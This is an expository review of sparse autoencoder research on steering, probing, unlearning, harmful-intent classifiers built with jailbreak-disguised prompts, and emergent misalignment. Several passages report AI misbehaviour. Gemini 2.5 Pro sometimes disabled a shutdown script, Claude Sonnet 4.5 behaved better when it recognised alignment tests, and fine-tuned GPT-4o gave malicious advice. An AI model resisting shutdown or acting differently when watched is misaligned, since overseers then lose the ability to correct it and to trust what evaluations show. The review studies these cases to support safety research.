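Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, which ought to favour SAEs because each concept has a latent that supposedly represents it. For the methods that need training, they used 144 synthetic examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

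The simplest supervised method is difference in means. It averages the activations over the examples with the concept, subtracts the average over the examples without it, and uses the result as a direction:

w = mean(activations with the concept) − mean(activations without it)

One detects the concept by taking the dot product of an activation with w, and steers the model by adding a multiple of w to the activation. The only thing to optimise is the size of the multiple.

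For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it incorporated the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them scores 0. This matters because strong steering tends to make the rest of the answer worse. Wang and colleagues later used the same three criteria.

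| Method | Labelled examples? | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | no | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Finetuning, best method (LoReFT) | yes | not tested | 0.741 |
| Finetuning with LoRA (a small set of added weights) | yes | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one learned direction for both jobs) | yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | no | 0.695 | 0.165 |
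| SAE, latent chosen with labels | yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | yes | 0.914 | not tested |

These are averages over the four layers. Detection and steering need separate readings, because the SAE seems to have lost for different reasons.

In detection, sparse autoencoders did worse mostly because latents were chosen by their descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the latent instead, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed about 90% of the gap to difference in means. The dictionary had usually contained a decent detector, but the standard way of choosing latents had missed it. Even so, 0.917 isn't a demanding score here. Synthetic texts about a concept tend to use its vocabulary, and a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

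Choosing the SAE latent with labels made no difference to steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE, so detection skill is evidently a poor guide to steering. Difference in means and ReFT-r1 beat the SAE, but most other methods that add a direction did no better. All of these methods were far behind prompting, which asks the model to include the concept and scored more than five times as high as the SAE.

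### Choosing better latents

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor descriptions accounted for at least part of the SAE's result. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) took up this point in *Steering LLMs?* and offered what they call a partial rebuttal.

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic descriptions with human-written labels. Users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen took posts from eleven forums, measured the share of each post's tokens on which each latent fired, and looked for latents whose firing predicted a tag. They kept only tags with at least 50 posts and latents with a measurable effect on the model's output, and took up to 50 of the best latent-tag pairs from each forum.

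With these latents, SAE steering on Gemma 2 9B on several forums came close to AxBench's LoRA score of about 0.6. SAEs scored 0.14 to 0.19 on the same model in AxBench. One answer steered with the alcohol latent correctly gave the French for "good evening", then warned against excessive drinking, and scored 1.5 out of 2.

The improvement seems to come from the choice of latent. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random latents and their Neuronpedia descriptions, the results were largely consistent with AxBench's low scores, so their steering method doesn't explain the improvement. The latents their procedure chose also did better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia descriptions. Dropping the requirement of a measurable effect on the output reduced performance only slightly, so the match with human tags accounted for most of the improvement.

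LoRA's score isn't directly comparable with the SAE's, because LoRA was tested on AxBench's concepts and the SAE on forum tags, which are simpler. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on AxBench's concepts, and LoRA might well have too if Jørgensen and Hansen had tested it on the tags. The procedure also starts with latents that match a tag well. A user who wants to steer towards a particular concept can't choose from the best 50 pairs, and may find no good latent.

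Even with this help, SAE steering performed worse than prompting, and it failed on Llama 3.1 8B. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend SAE steering for products. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model and think it is useful in research for checking that a latent's label is correct.

Wang and colleagues reported better steering than with another rule for picking latents, but this doesn't show that SAEs steer as well as prompting. Their results also suggested that interpretability predicts steering performance better in sparser SAEs, but Jørgensen and Hansen steered about equally well with more latents active.

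*Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* reports that SAEs steer as well as supervised directions on a much narrower task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This is a good test case because researchers know in detail how small models do it, but it isn't representative of what people want to steer.

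### Removing dangerous knowledge

Steering can also suppress a concept, which is one way to attempt unlearning, another task in SAEBench. SAEs seem well suited to unlearning because one could find the relevant latents and switch them off.

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested unlearning on two small Gemma models, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Changing a single latent could make a model fail some of the questions with little effect on other subjects. Setting the latent to zero didn't work, so they had to set it to a negative value, which moves the activation away from the concept instead of just leaving the concept out.

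Feature splitting and the SAE's reconstruction error may explain why setting a latent to zero wasn't enough. If several latents and the error each carry part of the same knowledge, removing one latent leaves the rest of that knowledge in place.

When Farrell and colleagues intervened on several latents at once to cover more topics, the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. That method finetunes the model so that its activations on dangerous text become useless. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the SAEs or the way of intervening would have to improve before SAEs could compete.

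*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) claims success at unlearning by fixing latents only under certain conditions, which should limit the harm to unrelated text. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) pursues a related aim without retraining the model.

### Suppressing regular expressions

The best-known win for SAEs also involved suppressing unwanted output. A software company was using a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to make it fail. The company didn't want the tests to use regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, but the model kept writing them.

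In *Sieve*, Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) used SAE latents to detect when Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was about to write a regular expression and to steer it away. They trained SAEs on three of the model's layers, using a billion tokens of Python code and related instructions. Training took about nine hours on one A100 GPU, which is little compute by the standards of Anthropic's or OpenAI's SAEs.

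Karvonen, Pai and colleagues compared their SAE latents with directions from supervised probes, using datasets they had assembled themselves. Kantamneni and colleagues, who judge such claims strictly, describe the result as SAEs preventing regular expressions in a model's answers better than baselines when labelled data is scarce. In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks wrote that the result, if true, was the first known use of SAEs on a problem someone had encountered in real work, and that the company had already tried better prompts and asked a second model to rewrite the answers.

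In theory, an SAE should help when labels are scarce, and the SAEs' specialised training data may also have helped here, as in Anthropic's biology experiment. But this result covers one behaviour in one model, and Kantamneni and colleagues found no general advantage with scarce data across their 113 tasks.

The case study also left out a possible baseline. An ordinary program can easily spot regular expressions in code, so one researcher suggested checking the output every 100 tokens or so. If the model had used a regular expression, the system would go back, insert a comment telling it not to, and let it continue. This needs no access to activations, although regenerating text takes time. The company hadn't put the SAE method into production because it was prioritizing other work. The case study therefore shows that an SAE can solve a real problem, but not whether it was the most efficient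 way to solve it.

### Known concepts and cheap labels

Nearly all these tasks begin with a concept that already has a name, and with examples that are available or easy to get. This is true of front-page headlines, AxBench's 500 concepts, hazardous biology and regular expressions, and also of the harmful-intent experiment that Google DeepMind ran at about the same time. In such cases the labels specify the direction. An SAE must already have learned that direction in training that didn't target the concept, and someone then has to find the right latent among thousands of others.

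AxBench shows that labeled examples can be cheap, which weakens the argument for using a single SAE for every concept to avoid the expense of labels. Its synthetic examples cost less than $0.00006 each, so 144 examples of one concept cost less than one cent. Examples for 16,000 concepts, about the number of latents in a small Gemma Scope SAE, would cost under $140. A supervised dictionary is therefore also affordable when a language model can write convincing examples of the concepts, and Wu and colleagues trained and released some.

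The argument for sparse autoencoders is stronger when nobody can write labelled examples. A developer may want to know whether a model has an unwanted goal without knowing what that goal might be. They can't train a probe to detect it, because they don't know what to label. Developers can label examples of deception by a model that was told to deceive, but that model may differ internally from one that deceives without being told to, and examples of the second kind are rare. A probe trained on instructed deception could therefore score well in tests and still miss uninstructed deception.

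The comparisons above don't measure how SAEs perform on such problems, because each needed a known answer to compute a score. Kantamneni and colleagues say they can't rule out uses for SAEs on other tasks. They also point out that even a dictionary of a model's true features might give a classifier only a mild advantage, in which case losing to a linear probe is little evidence about whether the latents are real. The obvious place to look for an advantage is in discovering concepts that nobody had thought to label, but that work needs baselines too, since logistic regression also found the full stops in the ChatGPT data when researchers tried it.

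## What did Google DeepMind test in 2025, and why did it deprioritise the method?

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) without a good way to measure how well they worked. By early 2025 the team was unsure whether a language model has a set of true features to compare with the features an SAE learns. Smith and seven colleagues on the team thought an imperfect account of a model would still be useful if it could reveal, for example, that the model was only pretending to share its developers' goals. But they reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to do something so difficult, they should already do something useful that other methods can't. In March 2025 they published a test of this idea, in the same research notes as their work on high-frequency latents, and announced that they were deprioritising fundamental SAE research.

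### The prediction

The team wanted a downstream task, meaning one where success could be measured without reference to interpretability. The task also had to matter to people outside the field and be one where SAEs could plausibly have an advantage. The team chose to train classifiers to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts, and to test them on kinds of prompt missing from the training data.

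Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn. Noise is specific to the training examples, and a probe learns to ignore it if it has enough data. A spurious correlation holds for all data of the same kind as the training data but fails elsewhere, while the true signal holds everywhere.

A dense linear probe gives a weight to every coordinate of the activation, so it can easily pick up spurious correlations. The team assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and that a good SAE has latents for them. A probe limited to a few latents would then have to rely on those concepts, and should generalise better than a dense one.

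The team would have been encouraged if the SAE probe had beaten the baseline, or if it had scored close to the baseline while working in a substantially different way.

### Harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes

The training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The out-of-distribution set came from other sources and included prompts that look toxic but aren't.

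The team also altered prompts to make the task harder. It used jailbreaks, many of them role-play framings, to disguise harmful requests. These prompts kept the label "harmful" even if the model complied. Other alterations made a harmful-looking prompt harmless, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The team used two of the six jailbreaks and two of the four harmless alterations only in the out-of-distribution set, and preferred to put weaker jailbreaks in the training data. The dataset had 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

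DeepMind studied Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of the 9B model, and applied probes to its activations at layer 20, where the probes were most reliable. It had trained the original Gemma Scope SAEs for this model on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without the model's replies. The team worried that these SAEs lacked latents specific to chat, so it also finetuned SAEs on real conversations.

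Max-pooling, which takes each latent's maximum over the prompt, worked only slightly better than reading a single token at the end of the user's turn. It had helped Anthropic's biology classifiers more. Smith and colleagues suspect that Gemma gathers information about harm at the marker that closes the user's turn, so the rest of the prompt adds little.

### The results

The scores are AUROC, which the previous section called AUC. The last two rows give the loss relative to the dense probe on the raw activations.

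| Probe | Training data | Held-out prompts of the same kind | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, on the raw activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | much worse | much worse | worse, though sometimes close after finetuning |
| Up to 50 SAE latents | near perfect | near perfect | worse |
| Dense, on the original SAE's reconstruction | −0.0009 | −0.0018 | −0.048 |
| Dense, on the finetuned SAE's reconstruction | −0.0013 | −0.0024 | −0.039 |

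The sparse probes matched the dense probe on familiar prompts but fell behind on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The size of the gap is less clear. According to the notes' summary, the out-of-distribution results were distinctly worse, and a probe needs about 20 latents to fit the training data. According to the detailed account, five latents largely close the gap, though a small one remains.

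Finetuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap to the dense probe. The method of finetuning made little difference, and training new SAEs on chat data from scratch worked about as well. Adding the probe's own prompts to the finetuning data made no significant difference either. Smith and colleagues found this curious and thought noise might be hiding differences that a larger probing dataset would have revealed.

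### What the reconstructions lost

A sparse probe can fail because it uses too few latents or the wrong ones. A dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction avoids both problems, because the reconstruction includes every active latent. If the probe's direction is w and the SAE's error is e = x − x̂, then

w·x̂ = w·x − w·e

So the same direction gives different scores on the activation and the reconstruction only if part of the error lies along it.

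The dense probe's AUROC of 0.999 means that it ranked about one in 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in the wrong order. Lowering the AUROC by 0.048 raises that to about one in 20, and lowering it by 0.039 raises it to about one in 25. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the SAEs discard information about harmful intent, which fits the earlier finding that SAE errors contain structure the model uses.

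Alternatively, the reconstruction might still contain the true signal but make a spurious pattern easier to learn. The probe on the reconstruction learns its own direction from the training data, and it lost almost no performance on familiar prompts. Training a probe on reconstructions of some of the out-of-distribution prompts would help distinguish this from a loss of information, since the probe would do well if the information were still there.

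Finetuning closed about half the gap for probes on latents but recovered only about a fifth of the loss on reconstructions. It seems to have improved how the latents divide up the information more than how much of it they keep.

### A baseline with no room above it

The team had expected dense probes to be vulnerable to spurious correlations, but the dense probe made almost no mistakes on unfamiliar prompts. An SAE probe could therefore at best match it, and the experiment provides little evidence about cases where a dense probe generalises badly. The eight shifted tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues studied are better evidence on those cases, and SAE probes often did worse there too.

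The high baseline doesn't explain the SAE probes' errors, though, since nothing prevented them from reaching 0.999 too. The team was surprised that a linear probe could detect such a seemingly complicated concept, and concluded that developers could use probes, which take little compute, to monitor frontier models for unsafe behaviour.

SAEs had helped make the baseline this strong. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for separating the two classes seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked the data and found that only Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. The classes also had other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and the team removed these differences before the final comparison.

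Without this cleaning, the dense probe would presumably have learned the same patterns and generalised less well. The final scores therefore leave out part of what the SAEs contributed. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this, but think that with more time they could probably have found the faults by simpler methods, as Kantamneni and colleagues had done. They also point out that the SAE needn't come from the model being monitored. The faults are in the data, so an SAE for Gemma could help clean a dataset for a larger model that has no SAE.

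### Why the SAE probes may have failed

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations and guess that the truth is a mixture of them.

| Possible cause | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent isn't a simple function of a few of the model's concepts | Even a perfect SAE would fail, so the problem may be fundamental |
| The SAE learned the relevant concepts, but not cleanly | Better training might help |
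| The dictionary lacks some of the relevant directions | Better training might help |
| Latents represent spurious patterns as well as they represent real ones | Removing suspicious latents might help |

The probe on reconstructions gives some reason to doubt that the first explanation is enough. A dense probe can add up hundreds of concepts, so if the SAE had represented all of them faithfully, a complicated definition of harm would have hurt the sparse probes but not the dense probe on the reconstruction. Directions missing from the reconstruction would most simply explain why that probe did worse. The team thought it had, in effect, already removed suspicious latents by cleaning the data, which had helped both kinds of probe.

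The experiment also made Smith and colleagues much less sure of their original argument that an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

### From one result to a decision

The team called its probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction. Its decision also drew on negative results from Kantamneni et al. on probing, Farrell et al. on unlearning and Wu et al. on steering. The few successes against clear baselines mostly came from narrow settings, such as suppressing regular expressions. The latents also had known defects, including absorption, weak activations that nobody could interpret, and a tendency not to activate on examples where they should have.

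Smith and colleagues didn't think any single failure proved much, because nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs best. But they argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, convincing successes shouldn't be so hard to find. The community's large investment in SAEs had made most sense when they seemed likely to transform the rest of interpretability. That now looked less likely, so Smith and colleagues speculated that the field was over-invested in SAEs.

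The negative results were not fully independent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who co-wrote the March notes, had also worked on the study of 113 datasets by Kantamneni and colleagues, and Conmy had worked on Farrell's unlearning study. This overlap is less worrying because the researchers had reason to want SAEs to succeed. The DeepMind team had put a year's work into the method, and Kantamneni and Engels wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they had really wanted SAEs to win.

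A better objection is that few people had looked for successes, so finding few is weaker evidence against the method. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of five earlier studies, three of which had positive results.

Smith and colleagues said explicitly that SAEs weren't useless and that others shouldn't all stop working on them. They planned to keep using SAEs themselves, particularly to investigate mysterious behaviour, and could imagine returning to the research if someone made progress on the main defects. They advised others to spend less effort on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity and more on finding out why SAEs fail at practical tasks. They gave Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, as an encouraging example. They also suggested looking for ways to train acceptable SAEs with less compute, since people who only want a useful tool may not need the best possible dictionary.

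### What a strong baseline proves

The decision started a discussion on X, which Marks copied into the comments on the notes. Tom McGrath, a co-author of the feature-manifold paper, wrote that he was excited about this kind of research because unsupervised learning is the only way to learn something new. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that finding unknown concepts was still promising. The team had been testing the stronger hope that SAEs would represent concepts crisply and, ideally, break activations down completely.

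Marks disagreed that sparse probing tests those hopes. Even if an SAE broke down every activation perfectly into concepts people understand, he thought sparse probes on its latents might not generalise much better than dense ones. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is a claim about classifiers rather than about SAEs or even neural networks. He thought the arguments for that claim were fairly weak to begin with.

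Nanda answered that the evidence as a whole had changed his mind, and that his team disagreed about how much weight this experiment deserved. He still thought that if SAEs are built to be useful, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been content with a score slightly below the linear probe's, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

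Marks then argued that poor reconstruction or unclear latents should lower confidence in SAEs specifically, while an ordinary method beating an SAE at a task usually means that interpretability as a whole is less necessary for that task. He counted linear probes as an ordinary method, because someone who uses a probe only as a classifier never examines its direction and learns nothing about the model.

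A newly discovered baseline that matches an earlier SAE success can show the value of another interpretability method, or show that interpretability is less necessary than it seemed. Linear probes also turned out to find spurious correlations, which mostly shifted the credit from SAEs to another interpretability method. Semantic search, however, did well in a game where researchers had to work out a model's hidden goal, and Marks concluded that people can understand training data without interpretability better than he had realised.

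This distinction is useful, and it makes the headline comparison weaker evidence about SAEs than it first seems. But by Marks's own reasoning, the probes' worse performance on SAE reconstructions should count against the SAEs. A perfect SAE would have no reconstruction error, so a probe on its output would do as well as one on the raw activations.

Conmy agreed with much of what Marks wrote and said he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general. He had moved to other work with model internals and to evaluations. He still thought SAEs were underperforming relative to the investment in them.

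Marks thought a fairer test would have a person choose which latents a probe may use, based on their understanding of the latents. Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried having a language model prune the latents. This helped little, but it isn't a strong counterexample because the remaining latents themselves generalised badly.

### Whose concept of harm?

Another commenter compared SAEs to clustering algorithms. In this view, SAEs can give a quick first impression of what is in a model, but they leave odd gaps and draw boundaries in strange places, and a supervised method will probably do better once someone has a hypothesis.

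Marks largely accepted this description. He added that many people had wanted SAEs for "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and accurate account of a model's computation, and that these people had good reason to be disappointed. He had never relied on that plan. Like the DeepMind team, he thought that if interpretability will ever be useful, a rough version should be useful already. They mainly disagreed about which tasks would show this.

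Marks expected most of the value to come from cases where nobody can collect data that isolates the unwanted behaviour. For example, one model may give its best estimate of the correct answer, while another gives its best estimate of what the human believes. The two behave identically whenever the human is right, so a probe trained on those examples can't learn to distinguish them. He and his colleagues had earlier used SAE latents to remove gender information from a profession classifier without labelled gender data. He admits the result is less convincing because deleting gendered words later worked well too. Someone else doubted that the problem would arise often if people put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

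Another commenter thought the harmful-intent test was unfair to SAEs because it began with a human definition. The model might have its own concept that is similar but not identical to harmful intent. A good SAE would find the model's version, and a sparse probe built on it would make errors by the human standard. The commenter suggested predicting something the model does, such as whether it will refuse a request. This would better test whether the latents match the model's own concepts. It wouldn't make SAEs better monitors, though, because a developer who wants to block harmful requests needs a classifier that uses their own definition.

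### From March to December

The team planned to move on to three topics. The first was model diffing, which compares two versions of a model to find out what changed. The second was model organisms of deception, which are models that researchers train to deceive so that they can study a known case. The third was interpreting thinking models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

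By the end of 2025, the team's change of direction went well beyond SAEs. Robert Wiblin wrote in his introduction to an interview with Nanda that Nanda considered the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability probably dead. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published around the beginning of December, explained that the team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team instead chose problems that seemed important for the safety of advanced AI and measured progress with "proxy tasks", objective tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal. It also recommended trying the simplest methods first.

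One example of the team's move away from dictionaries is a model-diffing project it supervised, in which researchers compared a reasoning model's token predictions with those of its base model. The predictions differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model checks its earlier work. The base model could continue reasonably well from "Wait" but was bad at predicting when to write it. A hybrid that used the reasoning model for that prediction recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

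In the other example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by having to finish its maths problems and also allow the shutdown. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. The team stopped there because this simple method had worked.

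Google DeepMind later said it had made significant tactical errors in its 2024 SAE work. The team felt that it had learned little in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could provide an interpretable representation of any activation. It had found designs with lower error, but didn't know how low the error needed to be or what a reduction would allow anyone to do. The same criticism applies to the scaling laws, which predict that error very precisely but not how useful a reduction would be. The team thought it would have struggled to reach any confident conclusion about SAEs without testing them on practical tasks.

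The team concluded that SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but that someone with a clear question should build a dataset for it. It cited Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that had learned to recognise alignment tests and behave well in them. When researchers steered the model away from this awareness, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs didn't improve on it. The team admits that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the same case to argue for testing research against concrete safety goals.

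Google DeepMind cites one contrary result, from Nguyen and others, in which SAEs seemed better for building classifiers of personal information, although they did worse when the data was only in English.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the new approach because interpretability methods have overhead that the baselines they compete with don't, so the work that survives is whatever scored well, whether or not it produced any understanding. This is a reasonable objection to the harmful-intent experiment, which judged methods on accuracy alone. It applies less to some of the tasks the team now recommends, such as extracting a hidden goal from a model or predicting how a change to the prompt will affect its behaviour, because those are hard to do without understanding something about the model. The team also concedes that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs,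 and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. But they think the field already does plenty, because many researchers enjoy it most.

### Why the team released more SAEs

In December 2025, a few weeks after publishing this criticism of its own work, the team released Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues explain that other researchers were increasingly using SAEs to study model behaviour and trace multi-step computations. The official announcement cites work enabled by the first Gemma Scope on hallucinations, secrets stored in a model, and training safer models. It also confirms the storage and parameter figures given earlier, so the team was still willing to devote substantial resources to supplying SAEs to others.

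In March, Google DeepMind deprioritised research into better SAEs, and its later release of new SAEs didn't reverse that decision. The new SAEs used a version of the Matryoshka loss that the team had praised in March. Google DeepMind recommends dictionaries of about 262,000 latents for most purposes, rather than the widest ones it released.

McDougall and colleagues' list of open problems reflects the change in the team's views. They were interested in large-scale circuit analysis and debugging strange behaviour, and less excited about research into new SAE designs. They also asked other researchers to look for downstream tasks for comparing SAEs with simple baselines.

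## Where have sparse autoencoders been useful since?

The best results since March 2025 have come from using SAEs to find patterns that nobody had specified in advance. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues make the general case for this use. They accept that SAEs may be worse than other methods at acting on known concepts, but argue that they are powerful tools for discovering unknown ones. A concept is known if it is an input to the task and unknown if it is the output. Someone training a probe for the names of basketball players has already chosen the concept, while someone asking what makes people click on a headline is looking for one. An unknown concept can still be a familiar idea, such as surprise, if the researcher didn't know beforehand that it was the relevant one.

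Unreliable latents are also less of a problem for discovery. A latent that fires on only half of all surprising headlines is a poor detector of surprise, but it can still suggest that surprise matters. A language model can then label every headline for surprise, and the researcher can test the idea on those labels without the SAE. However, this test only catches bad suggestions. If the dictionary has no latent for a concept, or absorption has left the latent with too few cases to stand out, the SAE won't suggest the concept and the researcher won't know it was missed.

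The distinction fits the negative results, since probing, steering and unlearning all begin with a named concept. But it doesn't show that SAEs are better than other methods at discovery. When Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to look for spurious correlations and bad labels, simple baselines did about as well. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that some recent work reports good results on known concepts, and that some researchers think the most important problems involve known concepts. Marks guessed that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from finding problems nobody had anticipated.

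### Hypotheses from labelled text

Sparse autoencoders have most clearly outperformed baselines in hypothesis generation, where the task is to find which concepts in a set of texts predict a given outcome. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), the same five researchers who wrote the defence, reported this result in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*.

The HypotheSAEs method first trains a TopK SAE on embeddings of texts. A regression that sets most weights to zero then selects the latents that best predict an outcome, such as engagement. Finally, a language model describes what the texts that activate each selected latent have in common. In a dataset of news headlines, this produced the hypotheses that expressing surprise increases engagement and that asking the reader a question reduces it.

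A description can fail even if its latent predicts the outcome well, because the two may not pick out the same texts. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much predictive power this can cost. For an outcome between 0 and 1, let the separation be the difference between its average with and without the concept, ignoring the sign. Then

separation of the description ≥ separation of the latent − (1 − r)/q

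Here r is the lower of two rates: how often the latent fires when the concept is present, and how often the concept is present when the latent fires. The denominator q is the share of texts without the concept or the share on which the latent does not fire, whichever is smaller. If the latent has a separation of 0.30, r is 0.85 and q is 0.95, the description's separation must be at least 0.14. If r falls to 0.70, the formula no longer guarantees any separation.

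Movva and colleagues used HypotheSAEs to generate 60 hypotheses about headlines, political speeches and restaurant reviews. Forty-five were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three baselines. On synthetic datasets with known answers, HypotheSAEs beat the baselines by at least 0.06 in F1 score. It was also more than ten times as fast as recent methods that rely on language models throughout, and cost less than a tenth as much, because one pass through the SAE computes every latent's value for a text. A standard topic model cost about the same as HypotheSAEs.

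The most informative baseline omits the SAE and selects coordinates of the text embedding directly. It produced worse hypotheses, so the sparse dictionary seems to help. But this SAE describes text embeddings, so its success is not evidence that latents reveal how a language model computes its answers.

Other researchers have extended the approach. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step to control for other variables the researcher names. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for linguistic signs of AI-written text and reports that these signs make strong classifiers, so discovered concepts can be useful for detection too.

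### Comparing models by their answers

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) used a similar approach to compare language models. Its co-authors include Smith and Nanda, who had helped write DeepMind's March notes. The method needs an SAE for only one model, which can process text produced by any other. Jiang and colleagues ran the text through Llama 3.3 70B with a Goodfire SAE of 65,536 latents, and recorded each latent's maximum activation over each document.

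One way to compare two sets of answers is to calculate how often each sparse autoencoder latent fires in each set and find the largest differences. A language model relabels and summarises those latents, and another checks how often the proposed properties occur. In one comparison with nine other frontier models, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often and invited further interaction 46 points more often.

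The baselines had a language model compare pairs of answers, then summarised or clustered the differences it proposed. They cost two to eight times as much as the SAE method and found smaller differences on average. The SAE method also uses a language model, so the comparison shows the benefit of adding an SAE to one. The cost advantage will depend on the language model used.

The SAE also did better than a language model at finding unexpected correlations. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with artificial correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE recovered the correlations, while the language model found them inconsistently when the texts were reordered. Applying SAEs to the training data for Tulu 3, an open model, helped reveal that the model had learned to use the phrase "I hope it is correct" when given specially formatted maths prompts.

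Only 61,521 of the SAE's latents had descriptions. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because Goodfire had removed many harmful features. If so, someone using this SAE to search for harmful behaviour could miss it.

### Emergent misalignment

The most detailed safety example concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave maliciously in unrelated conversations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on datasets of 6,000 wrong answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

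The OpenAI team looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. For each latent, they calculated

change = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

over 44 prompts that tended to bring out the bad behaviour. They took the 1,000 latents with the largest increases and steered the model with each one. This left ten that produced the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

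The most effective latent, called "toxic persona", fires on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the others represented sarcasm. The team suggests that the model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with the rest of their behaviour.

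The toxic persona latent also gave an early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent separated the aligned and misaligned models perfectly, but the team had picked it partly because it was active in nine of those misaligned models, so new models would be a fairer test.

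Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had the impression that they made progress faster with SAEs than with simpler ways of finding directions, but they gave no figures. SAEs were not essential for finding this kind of direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Soligo and others found that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction in activation space. The 2026 paper itself extracts a group of persona directions before any model has become misaligned, and tests them against random directions. The repair did not require an SAE either, since fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment rate to 0.1%.

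The SAE therefore mainly contributed a readable list of candidates, including several sarcastic personas alongside the toxic one, which gave the team specific hypotheses to test. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) builds on this method to trace misalignment back to training data. It compares the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field, so that changes caused only by the subject matter cancel out.

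The OpenAI team acknowledge that this was a relatively easy audit. They already knew about the behaviour, could measure it with prompts, and were comparing models before and after a short fine-tuning run. They also ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that revealed the misalignment. The toxic persona latent and three sarcastic persona latents were still among the top 100. But they used the known behaviour to check which latents caused it, and they don't know how well an unsupervised version of that step would work.

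After longer training, a single SAE may no longer suit both versions of the model. A crosscoder is an alternative that learns one dictionary for both versions, in which each latent has a separate decoder direction for each version. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers look for latents whose decoder direction is much longer in one version than in the other, which suggests that the feature is specific to that version.

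### Can a discovered latent control the model?

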